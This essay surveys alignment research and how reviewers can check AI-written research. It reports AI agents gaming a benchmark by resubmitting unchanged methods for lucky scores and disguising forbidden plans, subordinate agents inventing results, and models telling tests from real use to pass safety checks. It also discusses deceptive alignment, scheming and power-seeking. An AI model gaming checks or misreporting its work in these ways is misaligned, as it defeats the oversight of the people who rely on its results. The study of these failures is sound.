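Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent would get from there by acting optimally. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent stays forever in the outcome it picks, a state that leads to one outcome has a power of 1/2. A state that leads to two has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

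From these results they conjectured that, when agents care enough about the future, the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The proofs are not in dispute, but little about trained networks follows from them. "Most" in the theorems refers to ways of assigning rewards, and developers don't assign rewards at random. If nine out of ten training runs produce an agent that prefers the single outcome on the left, then nine out of ten of the trained agents will go left, even though four of the six reshufflings still favour the right. The theorems also describe agents that act optimally for some reward, and a trained network need not act optimally for any simple reward. The counting argument for scheming, which Turner also rejects, has a similar weakness.

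Turner now regards his theorems as an example of counting the wrong thing, and says the thousands of hours he spent on them were misdirected. He finds it implausible that people will one day say alignment depended on this work. A researcher who had discussed the paper with colleagues at DeepMind disagreed and thought others could build on its definitions to design systems without power-seeking incentives. The paper had also helped persuade machine-learning researchers, who took a formal conference paper more seriously than an informal essay. But if the theorems imply little about trained networks, the proofs made the worry about power-seeking more convincing to those researchers without giving them much more evidence for it. Reviewers of AI-written theory will have to watch for the same effect.

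Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power may be useful for many goals, that many agents may therefore seek some of it, and that they may seek so much that humanity permanently loses control. He finds money useful, for example, but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In the theorems, power only means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek power in this sense.

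His cleverest objection uses the theorem itself. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The agent counts one sheep in the first state, two in the second, and so on. If Dreamland has eight states and there are two outcomes outside it, entering Dreamland is best in 80% of cases by the simple calculation. Developers could apparently make an agent safe by adding more of these states. A defender will reply that a sensible agent would see that the states are all much alike. But then the number of states doesn't matter until someone knows how the agent values them, and shutdown looked unattractive only because it counted as one state.

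Thorstad adds that reshuffling an agent's values doesn't show what values it could easily have had. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Listing more crimes increases the number of reshuffled values that favour a crime, but it doesn't make this person more likely to commit one.

He is less convincing about current models. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused for sensible moral reasons, but a good answer is weak evidence of how a model will act in a long task with real tools. His argument that a superintelligence would learn enough morality to prefer shutting itself down to disempowering humanity also assumes much of what the two sides disagree about. His objections show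 that the theorems don't establish a catastrophic risk, but they don't show that the risk is small.

The theorems are still useful because they show that the argument also depends on the assumption that training leaves an agent's goals close to arbitrary. Researchers can look for evidence about that assumption in trained models.

### Reward and other suggestive words

Turner blames much of his lost time on the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. In a simple version of the method, each update to the network is

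change in *θ* = *α* × *A* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*).

Here *θ* stands for the network's parameters, π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that it takes action *a* in situation *s*, and ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The step size is *α*, and *A* measures how much better the result was than expected. The reward affects the update only through *A*, so it controls how strongly training encourages or discourages an action. The equation doesn't determine whether the network represents the reward or pursues it as a goal, so people have to examine trained networks to find out.

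In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning looked unpromising because it tends to produce systems that seize control of their own reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback later became one of the main ways of making language models behave as their developers want. Bostrom drew a conclusion about which methods would be useful, so Demski's defence of such arguments, that wireheading is an objection and not a forecast, doesn't help here. This is one of the clearest cases of bad advice about a research direction based on alignment theory.

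Turner has similar complaints about "optimal", "goal" and "training selects for". People can use these words to carry a conclusion from one case to another without arguing that it still holds. For example, the agent in the racing video game went round in circles because training had directly rewarded it for that. People cite it as evidence that a future AI might decide on its own to take control of its reward, but that would have a different cause. Turner recommends replacing the words, at least in one's own thinking, with a description of what happens in training.

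Several people replied that words like "reward" do little harm to someone who also knows the training process well. One cited a well-known argument that an AI trained by ordinary methods might seize power, and said it would work just as well if "reward" were replaced with "whatever training reinforced". Turner thinks that without the word, it is harder to justify expecting the AI to have one particular goal rather than another. Another reply was that long substitutes use up working memory, and that it is easier to keep a concrete example in mind and check each step of the argument against it.

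Another commenter had met these confusions mostly among newcomers, including fellows at MATS, and much less among senior researchers or people who had worked a lot with real models. The commenter suspected that this happens because very junior people recruit even more junior ones and pass on short arguments full of suggestive words. This is reassuring about experts but not about theoretical courses, whose students are often newcomers. A course with no experiments also leaves out the practical experience that seems to protect people from the words' misleading connotations.

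### A retrospective on both traditions

In 2026 Ngo began publishing a history of the past decade of alignment research. Its second part, *What just happened?*, is about researchers who expected developers to reach human-level AI by scaling existing methods, without new insights into intelligence. Paul Christiano called this "prosaic AGI". Ngo thinks events have proved them right, and that Christiano was also right to expect a much slower take-off than Yudkowsky did. On two of the field's largest questions, the people who stayed closest to machine learning therefore did better than Yudkowsky, the best-known theorist.

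Ngo is much more critical of what they did with the prediction. Christiano and others had theoretical proposals for supervising systems cleverer than people, but Ngo argues that their later engineering had little connection to those proposals. Much of it was training language models with human feedback. This worked so well that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of one more than 100 times larger that lacked the training. Ngo also thinks someone who only wanted more capable AI would have done nearly the same work. Christiano disputes how much this work contributed to ChatGPT.

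Ngo also thinks that Christiano's framework ruled out a promising option. It contrasted working on prosaic AI with trying to understand intelligence, as though such understanding were useful only for building an AI from scratch. Ngo hopes that people can use a theory of agency to align neural networks that others built without one. He works on such a theory, so he has an interest in this conclusion, though he says he was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in the field.

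Readers of the first part challenged Ngo's kinder treatment of the theorists. One pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had spent years planning to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo answered that the plan failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve the theory and the institute never got past it. That counts in favour of the plan's safety, but it also means the institute never learned whether the later steps would have worked. An early contributor to agent foundations wrote that the field is extremely enjoyable but has little connection to the AI systems companies are building now.

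Some of the mistakes Ngo describes came from arguments that no experiment had tested. Many researchers justified speeding up AI by saying that rapid progress now would use up the easy improvements and make later progress slower and safer. Ngo thinks people applied this argument to whichever kind of progress they already wanted to work on. He finds it more natural to expect early progress to lead to more progress later. Researchers who trained models every day found the argument persuasive, and they couldn't test it with their experiments.

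## What reviewers of AI-written research have had to catch

A few researchers have studied what reviewers of AI-written research need to know by giving AI agents real research problems and recording what was wrong with the results. Their findings are more direct evidence than the history of alignment theory.

### Two papers that experts rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two machine-learning papers and gave each one to an AI agent. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to rented processors and the web. Researchers who had written the papers, and had already spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' work as they would a submission to NeurIPS.

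One question was whether developers can split a language model's personality into traits and control each one by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This matters for safety because a model's persona can affect whether it cheats. The agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on one after five hours because some early results looked good. It chose five traits, including "cheerful" and "verbose", and fine-tuned models on text typical of each. It mainly measured how many of a model's words came from a list associated with the trait.

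David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper, called this "a weak and potentially circular measure". A model that has only learned to repeat cheerful words will score well on it. He saw no principled reason for choosing those five traits, and the results didn't hold up when the agent extended the set to ten. He also wanted a comparison with a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, to help show how much of the pattern came from fine-tuning of any kind. He gave the paper 2 out of 6, a rejection.

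The other question was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when new data make such a model less accurate, but not when the data have changed harmlessly. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this "a huge leap" and gave the paper 1 out of 6.

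The agent had also proposed a simpler alarm that used only the model's predictions, which Nguyen recognised as essentially a published method. The alarm's score fell from 0.76 on synthetic changes to 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The agent had also rewritten a rival method from scratch instead of using the public original code, so nobody could be sure the comparison was fair.

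The agents were competent engineers. They fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and reported their negative results honestly. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the agent in charge caught every case. The AI reviewers that the agents consulted also raised many of the experts' objections, including that a few failed signals don't rule out the rest. But the reviewers listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Nguyen and Africa were better at recognising which objections were fatal.

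Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. They repeated the table-data experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failings, though that agent found a dataset with real changes. They plan to test stronger models, which may do better.

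Before the experiments, twelve collaborators who work on AI research and policy estimated the chance that the agents would produce an acceptable paper, and their median estimate was 30%. Seven thought that a failure would come from poor creativity and judgment. Nine of the eleven who predicted specific events expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which didn't happen. The group therefore predicted the agents' poor creativity and judgment better than their technical ability.

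### Ten failures with a score to improve

AI agents did much better when people gave them a number to raise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten problems that public benchmarks already measure:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with disguised harmful requests
- obeying instructions hidden in documents or data
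- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty.

For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to train a small open model and saw the resulting scores. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, similar to performance gap recovered but with a perfect score as the ceiling.

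The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its ordinary average would be 40%, but its geometric mean would be zero. Using the geometric mean made it harder to succeed by exploiting one flawed benchmark.

On all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced the problem in simulated conversations.

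Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the problems. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 had been equally good, with normally distributed errors in their scores, the highest score would have been about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also found that agents did no better when they started from a human idea, which suggests that human research taste adds little when good benchmarks exist. This finding is much weaker evidence about problems without benchmarks.

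People had already made many of the important decisions, including which ten problems, benchmarks and rules against cheating to use. For each candidate benchmark, they read about 25 questions and 25 of a model's answers to check that the marking was right and that the model had misbehaved rather than misunderstood the question.

They also decided what would count as success. They defined "deception" as saying, under pressure, something the model knew to be false. The unseen benchmark tested the same kind of lying in new situations, so a good result doesn't show that the model would refuse to lie when instructed to. A deceptively aligned model could also pass by telling the truth throughout the tests. Chen and colleagues don't claim that their result rules this out, and a reviewer who had studied deceptive alignment would be less likely to think it does.

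In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Both scores came from simulated audits, the kind of test the agent had optimized for. Anyone who knows Goodhart's law should want a different test before concluding that the two versions are almost equally safe.

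### A test too coarse to notice a decline

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged a model's general abilities. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on an ability test lay entirely below the original model's interval. Suppose a model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly. The interval then extends by

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.064,

or about 6 percentage points, on either side. The intervals stop overlapping only when the score falls by nearly 13 points.

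All ten of the reported methods passed the capability check, even though the ability to follow instructions fell under every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged. Someone who read only the abstract would learn that the methods "largely" preserve general capability. To spot the problem, a reviewer needs to ask how large a decline the check could have missed, which is a routine question for a good experimenter.

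An AI monitor separately found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result, though agents that tried harder to hide their cheating might have gone undetected.

### Which knowledge would expose each error

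| Error | Study | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting trait words after training on text full of them | Kirgis and colleagues | Experimental skill or theory: this is the causal form of Goodhart's law |
| Concluding that no signal works because a few failed | Kirgis and colleagues | Experimental skill or theory, though ordinary logic is enough |
| Relying on small, hand-picked or synthetic data | Kirgis and colleagues | Experimental skill |
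| Presenting a published method as a contribution | Kirgis and colleagues | Neither: the reviewer has to know the earlier papers |
| Inventing or misreporting a result | Kirgis and colleagues | Neither: someone has to check the records |
| Passing a method that weakens instruction-following | Chen and colleagues | Experimental skill, especially statistics |
| Resubmitting a method until it gets a lucky score | Chen and colleagues | Neither: someone has to read the logs |

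Theory would help with some of these errors, but a good experimenter already knows enough theory to catch any of them. This is evidence against the claim that reviewers today need long theoretical training. It is weaker evidence about superhuman research, which neither study examined. Theory mattered more for avoiding conclusions that the results didn't support, such as treating a better deception score as evidence against scheming.

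The table is also biased, because it contains only errors that somebody caught. It leaves out any problems that everyone involved in these studies missed, including any that theorists would notice.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Researchers can measure how much reviewers miss by planting errors in papers. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), human reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and training the reviewers helped little. This suggests that a short course would not improve review much, but it doesn't show that a longer education in a subject would help as little.

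AI reviewers can find many planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. He didn't count false alarms, so a system could have done well partly by objecting to everything.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions that Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. A reviewer can notice an omission only by knowing what ought to be there. This may be the best practical argument for theoretical training, because a theorist might notice that a shutdown study never tested whether the model builds a halt command into its software. But Africa was also responding to an omission when requesting a comparison with a model trained on ordinary instructions, and experimenters learn to expect that kind of comparison.

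Audits of AI-written research can also be much more accurate when they include the underlying records. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an experiment by Luo and colleagues on detecting hidden flaws in the methods of such research. Audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, on a balanced set of cases where guessing should be right about half the time. Audits that also used files from the research process were right 81.5% of the time. In a separate study by Beel and colleagues, four of seven AI-written manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that writes papers automatically, paired expert reviews with checks of the source files because AI-written papers can cite work that doesn't exist or describe methods that differ from the code.

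### Why AI errors may become harder to see

Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute give five reasons why errors in AI-written alignment research may be harder to find than errors in human work.

The most important is probably optimization for approval. Suppose an AI's papers contain ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and a reviewer catches only the obvious ones. Developers then train the AI on the reviewer's approval, which removes nine of the obvious errors and one of the subtle ones. The papers now have half as many errors, but the reviewer catches one in ten instead of one in two. The research has improved while the review has become much less useful for finding what remains. (The numbers are made up.)

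AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being evaluated that it is in a test. The mistake is easy to fix, but a reviewer who expects human errors may never look at the filename. Models can also pick up much subtler clues, such as who wrote a piece of text.

Another problem is volume. Chen and colleagues' agents produced far more methods than a person could rerun, and Bowkis and colleagues worry that reviewers under pressure to keep up will miss more errors. A larger body of evidence also has more hidden connections between its parts.

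Those connections may be stronger because the agents share weights and training data. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique, as did 95% of those for reducing power-seeking when techniques were described more broadly. The agents also read the same literature survey and one another's results, so this isn't clean evidence that shared weights cause similar research. A reviewer who saw dozens of these methods succeed would still have learned mostly about one approach.

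Finally, an AI might produce an argument for the safety of a superintelligence that no person can follow.

The reviewers easily saw the errors in Kirgis and colleagues' two papers, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. But this may not mean that these worries are premature, because the reviewers were unusually well prepared and the developers hadn't spent months training the agents to win those particular reviewers' approval.

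### Four tests that share an assumption

A shared assumption weakened the evidence from the ten reassuring papers, and it can also distort a reviewer's final estimate of the danger. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a system is unsafe and runs four tests. A safe system passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.18. Each pass multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 0.18/0.9 = 0.2. If the tests are independent, four passes reduce the odds to

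0.2⁴ = 0.0016,

which is a probability of about 0.16%.

Now suppose that all four tests assume the system can't recognise when it is being tested, and there is a 20% chance that this is false. If it is false, even an unsafe system passes each test with probability 0.9. After four passes, the odds that the system is unsafe are

0.8 × 0.2⁴ + 0.2 ≈ 0.201,

and the probability is 0.201/1.201, or about 17%. That is roughly a hundred times the first answer, from the same four results.

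More tests of the same kind hardly help. The probability is about 19% after two passes and never falls below 16.7%, however many tests the system passes. A single equally good test that doesn't rely on the assumption would lower it from 17% to about 4%. The four passes also raise the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 33%, because a system is more likely to pass when the tests can't expose it.

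In this example, theory could help the reviewer notice the shared assumption, since awareness of training is one of the conditions for deceptive alignment. Experiments could help estimate the 20%, for instance by measuring how often the system can tell a test from real use. A reviewer with only one of these skills could easily make a serious mistake.

Real evidence is harder to combine. Bowkis and colleagues point out that several papers can depend on one another as a group even when no two of them seem related. A new model can also change the connections. If it learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

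### Using experiments to improve judgment

Carlsmith takes a position between the theorists and their critics, because he expects automated experiments to improve how people evaluate conceptual research. AI agents could run huge numbers of trials of debate and other methods of helping reviewers. They could study how models' behaviour in areas people can check carries over to areas they can't. They could also examine models' internals on a much larger scale, which Carlsmith thinks would plausibly help quite a lot.

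This would make experiments useful to a theorist even if no experiment could settle the theorist's argument directly. For example, researchers could ask people to judge arguments with known flaws, with and without help from an AI critic. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using problems that are easy for experts but hard for others, or finished research whose results the AI hasn't seen. In both cases the experimenters know the right answer, so they can tell whether the help improves people's judgment or only their confidence.

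Conceptual research has few problems with agreed answers. A method that helps a non-expert find errors in physics might not help an expert assess a new theory of agency. Carlsmith acknowledges that breaking a problem into parts may not be enough, and doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even while watching AI systems debate it. He also notes that a scheming AI could interfere with experiments on how AI systems behave. Someone would therefore still have to make a partly conceptual judgment about how far the results apply.

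### Whether the bottleneck is institutional

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper, argues that the main limit on useful automated alignment research is structural barriers, not a shortage of intelligence. It disputes the view of some researchers and forecasters who expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of six to twelve months, with AI systems doing it faster as they become more capable. The paper concludes that progress depends on building institutions that can use automated alignment research.

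Expert review is one plausible limit on how much AI can speed up research. If a project takes eight weeks of research and two weeks of review, cutting the research time to zero would make it at most five times as fast. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each needed days of expert reviewers' time. Better AI reviewers might shorten this stage too, but people would first have to establish that those reviewers were reliable.

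The objection also suggests that training individuals is only part of the solution. Even a well-trained reviewer won't discover that an agent resubmitted the same method 20 times if the company supplies only the finished paper. Institutions can require complete records, pay for independent tests and give reviewers enough time to use them, but they still need people trained to know what to look for.

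Institutions may also have to keep reviewers from losing their skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI agents erodes the attention and critical thinking that supervision requires. The paper cites evidence that experienced programmers supervising coding agents often assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. It recommends rotating supervisors, making them pause at important decisions, and giving them work that preserves their skills. Much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from early studies of AI, so it isn't clear how quickly alignment researchers would be affected.

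If Mitchell and colleagues are right, this is a particular problem for experimental training. An experienced researcher may know from years of failed experiments when a dataset is too small or a comparison is missing. A newcomer who has always left the experiments to AI agents might never learn to notice these flaws.
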